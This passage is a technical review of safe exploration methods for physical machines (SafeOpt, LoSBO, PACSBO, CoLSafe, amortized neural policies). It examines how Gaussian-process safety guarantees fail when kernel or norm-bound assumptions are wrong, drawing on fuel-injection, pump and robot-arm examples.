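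| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 3.9 |

Going from 2 to 3.3 standard deviations seems a modest sacrifice to protect a run of 100 tests, but it helps only if the model's probabilities are accurate that far into the tail of the bell curve.

Real tests aren't independent, because they all measure the same function. If the model overestimates the safety margin in one region, several tests there are likely to fail together. This clustering makes a run with no failures more likely than the 10% above, but a run with any failures may have many.

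The learner also chooses its tests after looking at the data, which can raise the risk of each one. Suppose that 100 settings are unsafe, and that the learner has a 2.3% chance of misestimating each one badly enough to accept it. If the errors are independent, the learner has about a 90% chance of accepting at least one unsafe setting. If it then tests the accepted setting with the most uncertain estimate, it may well pick an unsafe one, so the probability that the next test is unsafe can be far above 2.3%. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer warn that tests chosen this way may be less safe than independently drawn ones. In their experiments, more than 95% of the tests were safe.

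The theorem of Zimmer and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that the model's uncertainty is correct. This assumption holds if the safety function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The model's probabilities then already account for how common unsafe settings are, and the learner chooses its tests using only data already included in the model.

If the safety function is instead a fixed but unknown function, as in the analysis of SafeOpt, a bound for the whole run requires the confidence intervals from the first section, which use the multiplier $\beta_t$ and assume a bound on the function's RKHS norm. The risk $\delta$ then applies to the whole run, regardless of its length or how the learner picks its tests.

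### Planning a ramp

An engine has a memory. The pressure in its fuel line depends on the current speed and on the speeds a few moments earlier, so a measurement at a steady setting reveals little about what happens when the driver accelerates. Zimmer and colleagues therefore give the model the recent history as its input,

$$x_k = (u_k,\ u_{k-1},\ \dots),$$

where $u_k$ contains the settings at time step $k$. The learner can't jump to an arbitrary history. It plans its inputs as a chain of ramps, each of which starts where the previous one ended, and has to choose only the next endpoint. In the experiments, each ramp had five measurement points.

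A second Gaussian process predicts a safety value $z$ at each of these points. For a fuel line with pressure $\psi$ and limit $\psi_{\max}$, the value is

$$z = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{\psi-\psi_{\max}}{\lambda}\right),$$

which is positive below the limit and negative above it. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the value falls as the pressure rises. The learner may run a ramp with $m$ points if

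$$P(z_1\ge 0,\ \dots,\ z_m\ge 0) > 1-\alpha.$$

Among the ramps that pass, the learner picks the one whose predicted responses have the covariance matrix with the largest determinant. This is the entropy rule again, since the joint entropy of bell-curve variables rises with the determinant. It discourages ramps whose points would all give the same information. Suppose one ramp has two points with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and another has two uncorrelated points with standard deviations of 0.7. The first has the larger total variance, 2 against 0.98, but its determinant is 0.10, against 0.24 for the second, so the learner runs the second.

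Zimmer and colleagues also proved that the average determinant of the chosen ramps shrinks at least as fast as $(\log n)^{d+1}/n$ after $n$ ramps, up to a constant, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The 2024 correction restricts the comparison with other ramps to those that share the same starting points. With seven inputs, the expression rises until $n$ is about 3,000 and then falls, so it doesn't help plan a run of a few hundred ramps. A small determinant doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because it can result from points that are individually uncertain but almost perfectly correlated. The theorem also doesn't establish how much of the safe region the learner will ever be allowed to test.

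Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer use a different rule for systems that change over time, such as an engine with a drifting sensor. Their learner picks the test that most reduces the average variance over the whole region, now and in the future. In a one-dimensional example, the learner has already measured at 1, and the inputs that matter are centred on 0. It would next measure at −0.55 under the version of the rule that ignores time, and as far from 1 as possible under the entropy rule. The time-aware rule produced better models of changing systems, including one for engine calibration, but the entropy rule did better when they removed the seasonal change from one of their test problems.

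### The fuel-injection test

Zimmer and colleagues tested their method on a high-pressure fuel-injection system in which the wrong combination of engine speed and actuation signal could push the pressure to a dangerous level, above the limit of 18 megapascals. The model had seven inputs: four engine speeds and three actuation signals, taken from the current and earlier time steps. The learner began with 25 ramps around a safe point chosen by an expert, then planned 250 more, which gave 1,250 measurement points. Over five repetitions, it reduced the prediction error and mapped the safe region faster than a learner that drew ramps at random and ran the first one to pass the same safety check. In a separate experiment on a synthetic system, a learner without a safety check broke that system's safety limit more than 40% of the time.

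The safety setting $\alpha$ was very loose in the fuel-injection test. The corrected paper gives it as both 0.5 and 0.8, apparently the old value and the new one. By the theorem, keeping the total risk to 5% over 250 ramps would require $\alpha = 0.0002$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the learner could run a ramp with a 79% predicted probability of exceeding the limit.

Two precautions make this less risky than it sounds. The system interrupts a ramp as soon as the pressure passes the limit, so a violation wastes a measurement without damaging a fuel line. The safety model also starts from a prior mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an unexplored point only a 2.3% chance of being safe. Even at $\alpha = 0.8$, the learner can't jump to regions where it has no data.

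### Computing the safety of a ramp

For a single point with predicted safety value $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of safety is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No such formula exists in general for several correlated points. If each of five points on a ramp is safe with probability 99%, the whole ramp is safe with probability between 95% and 99%, depending on how the errors at the points are correlated.

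Zimmer and colleagues estimate this probability by Monte Carlo sampling. They use the model to draw many possible courses of the safety value along the ramp, then compute the fraction that fall below zero. This is slow when the allowed risk is small. If the true risk is 0.001, only about one course in a thousand falls below zero, so an estimate accurate to about 10% takes 100,000 draws. The learner has to repeat the calculation for every candidate ramp while the staff wait to run the engine.

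Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, need far fewer draws, because they estimate the middle of a distribution and infer its tail. Let $Z_t$ be the uncertain safety value at point $t$ of the ramp, with a positive mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$. They rescale it to

$$X_t = \frac{\mu_t - Z_t}{\mu_t},$$

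the shortfall as a fraction of the predicted margin. The ramp is unsafe if $X_t$ reaches 1 anywhere. Let $\tilde m$ be the median of the highest value of $X_t$ along the ramp, and let $\tilde\sigma$ be the largest value of $\sigma_t/\mu_t$. If $\tilde m$ is at most 1, a version of the Borell-TIS inequality, a classical result about the maxima of Gaussian processes, gives

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \ \le\ 1-\Phi\left(\frac{1-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\right).$$

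For a single point the median is zero, and the bound equals the exact probability. For a ramp with $\tilde m = 0.2$ and $\tilde\sigma = 0.25$, the bound is 0.0007, so the ramp passes a limit of 0.001. With $\tilde m = 0.3$ the bound is 0.0026 and the ramp fails, although its true risk might be low enough. The median is easy to estimate because half of all draws fall on each side of it, whereas hardly any draws reach the tail.

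The algorithm starts with 100 draws and doubles the number until the result is clear enough to accept or reject the ramp. The version that Tebbe and colleagues prefer also counts the unsafe draws directly, in addition to using the median bound. Either method can accept a ramp, but only the direct count can reject one, because the median bound may overestimate the risk.

They tried this on the fuel-injection system and gave every method the same computing time. The table shows averages over ten runs at $\alpha = 0.001$.

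| Method | Ramps run | Prediction error | Share of inputs correctly classified as safe or unsafe | Unsafe training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of draws | 12.5 | 11.7 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Adaptive number of draws | 94.9 | 11.5 | 56% | 6.1 |
| Adaptive, with the median bound | 134.3 | 10.9 | 62% | 10.8 |

The method in the first row is a weak competitor because Tebbe and colleagues gave it about 3.3 million draws per safety check to be sure that it respected the limit. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the median bound, which increased the number of ramps by about 40%. These improvements shorten the wait between measurements, which matters if computing takes longer than measuring, but they don't reduce the number of measurements needed for a given accuracy.

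The last column is more troubling. The limit allowed 0.1% of ramps to be unsafe, but if each ramp added one training point, about 8% of the points were unsafe with the median bound and about 10% with the fixed number of draws. Even if each ramp added five, the shares were between 1% and 2%. The theorems of Tebbe and colleagues guarantee only that the algorithm rarely misjudges the risk according to the model, and the model was evidently wrong about this engine.

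The same method did much better on a smooth test function with two inputs. Its prediction error was half that obtained with the fixed number of draws, and only three training points were unsafe across ten runs. The published mean and standard deviation imply that all three occurred in the same run. Unsafe points are expected to cluster in this way when tests share the errors of one model.

### A policy trained in advance

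Even with faster safety checks, the learner still has to update its models and search for the best ramp before every test. In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) do this work before the experiment begins. They train a neural network that takes the data collected so far and the number of tests left, and returns the next input directly.

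The training uses no real measurements. A program draws thousands of random pairs of functions from Gaussian processes, one for the response and one for safety, with a safe area near the centre of the inputs. The network practises on these pairs and receives a score for each simulated run. The score rewards responses that are hard to predict from one another, which is again an entropy rule, and adds a safety term for each test,

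$$-\log\max(\gamma,\ p),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability that the test is unsafe. Li and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.05$, so the network gains nothing by pushing the risk below 5%.

This turns the safety limit into a trade-off. A test with a 50% risk loses $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ points compared with a test at 5%. If its response has ten times the standard deviation, its entropy is higher by the same amount, which offsets the loss. A conventional safe learner would reject the riskier test however informative it was.

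Li and colleagues compared the network with conventional methods on five tasks, including engine measurements and a fluid system with seven inputs, and ran each task five times. On every task, more than 95% of the network's tests were safe. Its final models were about as accurate as those of the usual Gaussian-process learners, though its errors were slightly larger on the fluid system and on one artificial function. The network was 10 to 600 times as fast as the other methods. On the fluid system, it took less than 0.1 seconds per test, while a conventional learner with a shortcut for fitting its Gaussian processes took about 8.4 seconds.

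There is no proven limit on the chance that a test proposed by the network is unsafe, or on the number of unsafe tests in a run. Li and colleagues reply that the guarantees of other methods depend on choosing the right model settings in advance, which engineers can rarely do. The criticism is fair, but the network still has no guarantee. If each test has a 95% chance of being safe, independently of the others, a run of 20 tests has only a 36% chance of having no violations. An engineer could check each proposed test with a Gaussian process before running it, but would lose much of the network's speed. Even a learner that picked its tests at random and used a Gaussian process only to check their safety took at least ten times as long as the network.

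*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* keeps the Gaussian process during the run but uses it to learn only the error in a linear approximation of the machine. The engineer supplies the approximation and a controller that stabilises the machine. In a simulation with two state variables, the prediction error fell from 1.113 to 0.029 as the data grew from 100 to 3,400 points. During the first three of the twelve rounds, only 37% of test points lay inside intervals that should have contained 95%, so accurate intervals can't explain why there were no violations in those rounds.

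The method also controlled three simulated water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. An exact Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per query, too long for a controller that acts every second. An approximation took about 0.03 seconds, but its error was roughly 10% larger. All levels stayed within the limits for about 2,000 seconds, while a controller without the safety check let one tank's level drop briefly to 44.8%.

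The theorem for this method covers a whole run if the risks of the separate steps add up to no more than $\delta$. For a total risk of 5% over 2,000 one-second steps, each step could carry a risk of only 0.0025%. The first safety certificate for the tanks used a risk level of 6%, and if that applied to every step, the theorem would guarantee nothing for the run. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't account for cumulative risk. The controller can also relax its safety condition, for a penalty, when no permitted input satisfies it, and the theorem doesn't cover those steps.

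## When the safety guarantee rests on a wrong assumption

In the fuel-injection tests of the last section, a correct theorem gave little protection because the model did not match the engine. Fiedler and colleagues examined the same weakness in SafeOpt and its variants. They ran the algorithms on functions they generated themselves, so they could count every unsafe test.

### What the interval depends on

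Every SafeOpt test is safe if the Lipschitz constant is right and the confidence intervals always contain the true function. The formula in the first section makes the intervals wide enough to do so with probability at least $1-\delta$, but it contains the information term $\gamma_t$, which is awkward to compute. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a sharper version that follows from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori and needs only the data at hand:

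$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\log\det\left(I + K_t/\lambda\right) + 2\log(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $B$ is the RKHS norm bound, $R$ limits the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the model and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between tested inputs. The true function must also belong to the kernel's function space.

The norm bound alone sets a minimum width for the intervals. If the norm is 10, the intervals must extend at least ten standard deviations to each side. With a noise variance of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier on the standard deviation is 13.7 after one test.

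In practice, researchers have used much smaller fixed numbers. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the multiplier to 2 for their quadrotor, the GoSafe experiments used 3, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that used the theoretical width. The proof depends on how likely the intervals are to hold, and nobody has shown this for a fixed multiplier, so the result can't be treated as the same guarantee with a somewhat larger $\delta$. Looking for a good multiplier by trial and error would risk unsafe tests.

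### How often the usual settings failed

Fiedler and colleagues drew 100 random functions of one input, each a weighted sum of basis functions for the squared exponential kernel, $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, with a norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether intervals of two standard deviations either side of the estimate contained the function everywhere. On average, the intervals failed in 27% of the data sets. The rate varied so much between functions that for most of them the intervals must have held nearly always or failed nearly always. By their description, the readings covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the intervals, which makes this a harsh test.

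An interval can fail without leading to an unsafe test, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value and gave the algorithm a correct Lipschitz constant. In the next table, final performance is how far the value of the learner's final choice was above the threshold, as a share of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

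| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Runs with an unsafe test, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
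| LoSBO, described below | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Their text reports 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for one generated function. The table shows that this was the worst of the hundred functions, and that the average was about a seventh as high. The worst case matters because the guarantee has to hold for every function that meets the assumptions. With a norm bound of 2.5, runs were unsafe 0.9% of the time on average, which is within the 1% that $\delta$ allowed, but 13% of the time for the worst function.

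The theoretical width prevented every unsafe test, but nearly a third of the runs never started, probably because the intervals were too wide even at the seed. After one reading with a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation at the tested input is about 0.1, so with a multiplier of 13.7 the interval extends about 1.4 on each side. If the seed's safety margin is smaller than that, the learner can't certify any new input until it has tested the seed repeatedly.

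Even with a correct norm bound, the safety guarantee can fail if the kernel is wrong. When the model's length scale $\ell$ was four times too long, unsafe tests occurred again even with the theoretical width. Fiedler and colleagues report them in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average. The 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also cites unsafe tests caused by wrong kernel settings.

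### A dip between two tested speeds

Suppose the engineer knows from exact readings that the pump is safe at 1,600 and 1,800 rpm, with vibration 1 millimetre per second below the limit at both speeds. At 1,700 rpm the machine resonates and this margin falls to −0.5 millimetres per second. The dip is shaped like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 rpm, so only speeds between about 1,673 and 1,727 rpm are unsafe.

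The engineer's model has a prior mean of zero and a squared exponential kernel with $\ell = 200$ rpm, which assumes that the margin changes slowly. At 1,700 rpm, the formulas from the first section give a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The true margin is nine standard deviations below that mean. With a multiplier of 2, however, the lower end of the interval is 0.75, so the engineer certifies a speed that ruins the bearing.

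A large enough norm bound would have prevented this. Under the formula for exact readings in the section on level sets, any assumed bound below 6.4 certifies 1,700 rpm as safe, and a multiplier of 2 corresponds to a bound of only 2.3. Every function in the kernel's space that passes through 1, −0.5 and 1 at the three speeds has a norm of at least 9.2. With a bound of 9.2 or more, the interval would include the true margin.

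For this dip, however, no norm bound would be correct over a continuous range of speeds. A bell-shaped dip belongs to the kernel's function space only if its standard deviation is greater than $\ell/\sqrt2$, which is 141 rpm for $\ell = 200$ rpm. With $\ell = 30$ rpm, the two readings would barely constrain the model's prediction at 1,700 rpm, so that speed would remain uncertified. But a flat curve would also produce two equal readings, so they give the engineer no reason to choose 30 over 200.

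### Why the norm bound is hard to know

The smoothest curve through the two readings has a norm of 1.1. If the readings are exact, this is the smallest norm of any function in the space that fits them, so the true norm is at least 1.1. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain why data alone can't also give an upper bound. More readings can raise the lower bound, but a narrower dip could always fit between the readings.

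The engineer would therefore have to know the norm from some other source. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that helps. For many kernels, it is a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with the most weight on the highest ones. This helps explain what the norm measures, but an engineer who hasn't yet measured the function doesn't know its frequencies. Other descriptions require the function's exact values or give only lower bounds on the norm.

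Guessing a high bound doesn't solve the problem either. In the table, doubling the correct bound stopped more than two thirds of the runs before they started, and an engineer with no intuition for the norm can't tell whether a bound of 20 is cautious or dangerously low. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on such a bound. The assumption is still in use, for example in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which assumes a known norm bound on the error of its prior model.

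### Certifying from slope and noise alone

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of any measurement error. After a reading $y$ at $x$, it certifies every $x'$ with

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The proof is that the true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$ and can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ between $x$ and $x'$. If $E$ and $L$ are correct, every test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified input to test, so a poor model can waste tests but can't make them unsafe. The user can therefore adjust the multiplier freely, even during a run.

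LoSBO assumes less about the function than SafeOpt does. With the squared exponential kernel, a norm bound of $B$ implies a Lipschitz constant of $B/\ell$, but a Lipschitz constant doesn't imply a norm bound. However, LoSBO assumes more about the noise. SafeOpt's theory allows Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. If the engineer sets $E$ to three standard deviations of such noise, there is a 13% chance that at least one of 100 readings is too high by more than $E$, so safety is no longer certain.

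In the example of the dip, the correct Lipschitz constant is about 3 millimetres per second for each 100 rpm. LoSBO then certifies only speeds within 33 rpm of a tested one, well short of the resonance. With a constant of 1, the value in the earlier pump examples, it would certify 1,700 rpm, as the smooth model did. Test data can't rule out this mistake either, because the steepest slope between tested points is only a lower bound on $L$. Estimating $L$ also takes tests, which would have to be safe too.

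An engineer can at least relate a Lipschitz constant, which limits a function's slope, to a physical machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. According to the 2026 review, however, finding an upper bound on the constant is not trivial in practice.

LoSBO's certificate is simpler, but it makes poor use of repeated measurements. Averaging narrows SafeOpt's intervals, whereas LoSBO certifies from single readings and subtracts the full $E$ each time. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the engineer has set $E = 2$ to be safe. At a speed with a true margin of 1, a reading can certify a new speed only if it is too high by more than 1, which happens about once in 2,300 readings if the errors are roughly bell-shaped. Averaging 20 readings would give the margin to within about 0.13.

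For the same reason, SafeOpt's theorem about finding the best reachable input doesn't carry over to LoSBO. Its proof relies on the certified set growing once the model's intervals are narrow, but in LoSBO the set can stay the same even then. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some contrived cases, though they never observed this.

In their experiments, LoSBO did better than SafeOpt given the correct norm bound. They attribute this to the multiplier of 2, which led LoSBO to choose less cautious tests without affecting safety. However, the noise was tiny, and they set the Lipschitz constant by computing it from the true function and adding 10%. None of the reported experiments tested LoSBO with a constant that was too small.

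### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, keep the norm bound but try to estimate it. They generate random functions that fit the readings and whose norms they can calculate. They use the average of these norms, plus an allowance for sampling error, as a lower limit on the bound. The user no longer has to know the norm, but the method assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average over all such random functions.

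Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use one of the largest norms instead of the average and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. If the algorithm uses the second-largest norm, then by their formula 64 random functions are enough to be 99% confident that this norm has a 90% probability of being at least as large as the true norm. With $\delta = 0.01$, the whole run is then guaranteed to be safe with a probability of about 89%.

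This proof assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The user shapes that distribution by choosing how large the random functions' coefficients may be, so the method still relies partly on guesswork. If the real function has a sharper dip than nearly all the simulated ones, the estimated norm will be too low.

Wenzel and colleagues instead study how the lower bound grows as the readings become denser. If $h_X$ is the largest distance from any input to the nearest reading, they fit the squared norm of the smoothest curve through the readings to

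$$c - c'\,h_X^{\,b}$$

and use $\sqrt c$ as the estimate. A second version adds up the expected future increases to obtain an upper bound. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ and one of their kernels, the true norm is 64.69, the estimate was 64.73 and the upper bound 65.03. Among the test functions whose true norm they knew, the upper bound fell short only once, by about 0.002%, for the same function with a different kernel.

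The method works without a known norm, but the function must be somewhat smoother than membership in the kernel's space requires. The theory behind the growth rate is exact only in the limit of ever denser readings, and any finite set might still be too sparse to reveal a dip. The method also doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel. Above all, it needs noise-free readings on a dense grid over the whole range, up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. An engineer could take these readings in a simulator, but many would be unsafe on the real pump.

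*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. The learner draws many functions from a distribution that the user chooses, adjusts each to fit the readings, and takes the highest and lowest values at each input as the ends of the interval. In an example with 1,000 inputs, the standard theory required 21,338 sampled functions, while a method that counts how many of them touch the edge of the interval required 674. The distribution can include functions with sudden jumps.

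The new assumption is that the true function, given the data, is another draw from the same distribution. If that distribution contains no narrow dips, the intervals will miss a narrow dip in the true function. The algorithm stayed within its limits in 20 tests on a real pendulum, but the guarantee applied to each test separately and allowed a 10% risk of exceeding them.

### Averaging nearby readings instead

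Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, drop the Gaussian process altogether. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, estimates the value at an input by a weighted average of the readings within a distance $\lambda$ of it (here a distance, not the noise variance). If the total weight of these readings is $\kappa > 1$, the error is, with high probability, at most

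$$L\lambda + \frac{2\sigma}{\kappa}\sqrt{\kappa\,\log\frac{D\sqrt{1+\kappa}}{\delta}},$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. The first term covers how much the function may change within the distance $\lambda$, and the second covers the noise. With $L = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $D = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 25 readings of full weight bring the bound down to 0.22. More readings can't bring it below 0.1, and a smaller $\lambda$ would leave fewer readings to average.

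Like LoSBO, CoLSafe replaces the kernel and norm assumptions with a known Lipschitz constant. Because it averages, it also tolerates Gaussian noise, and it provably stops after a finite number of tests with a result close to the best reachable one. In the dip example, it would fail if the constant were too small, as LoSBO would.

On a simulated robot arm, CoLSafe's certified set stopped growing within 60 trials, while SafeOpt's grew more slowly but ended up larger. At the end of a 410-trial run, SafeOpt took about an hour on a laptop to choose the next test, and CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. Baumann and colleagues attribute the difference to SafeOpt's Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. But a computer can invert a matrix for 410 readings in well under a second, so most of the hour probably went into other parts of SafeOpt's search. On the real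 arm, with three settings to tune, CoLSafe caused no failures and improved the controller sooner than SafeOpt.
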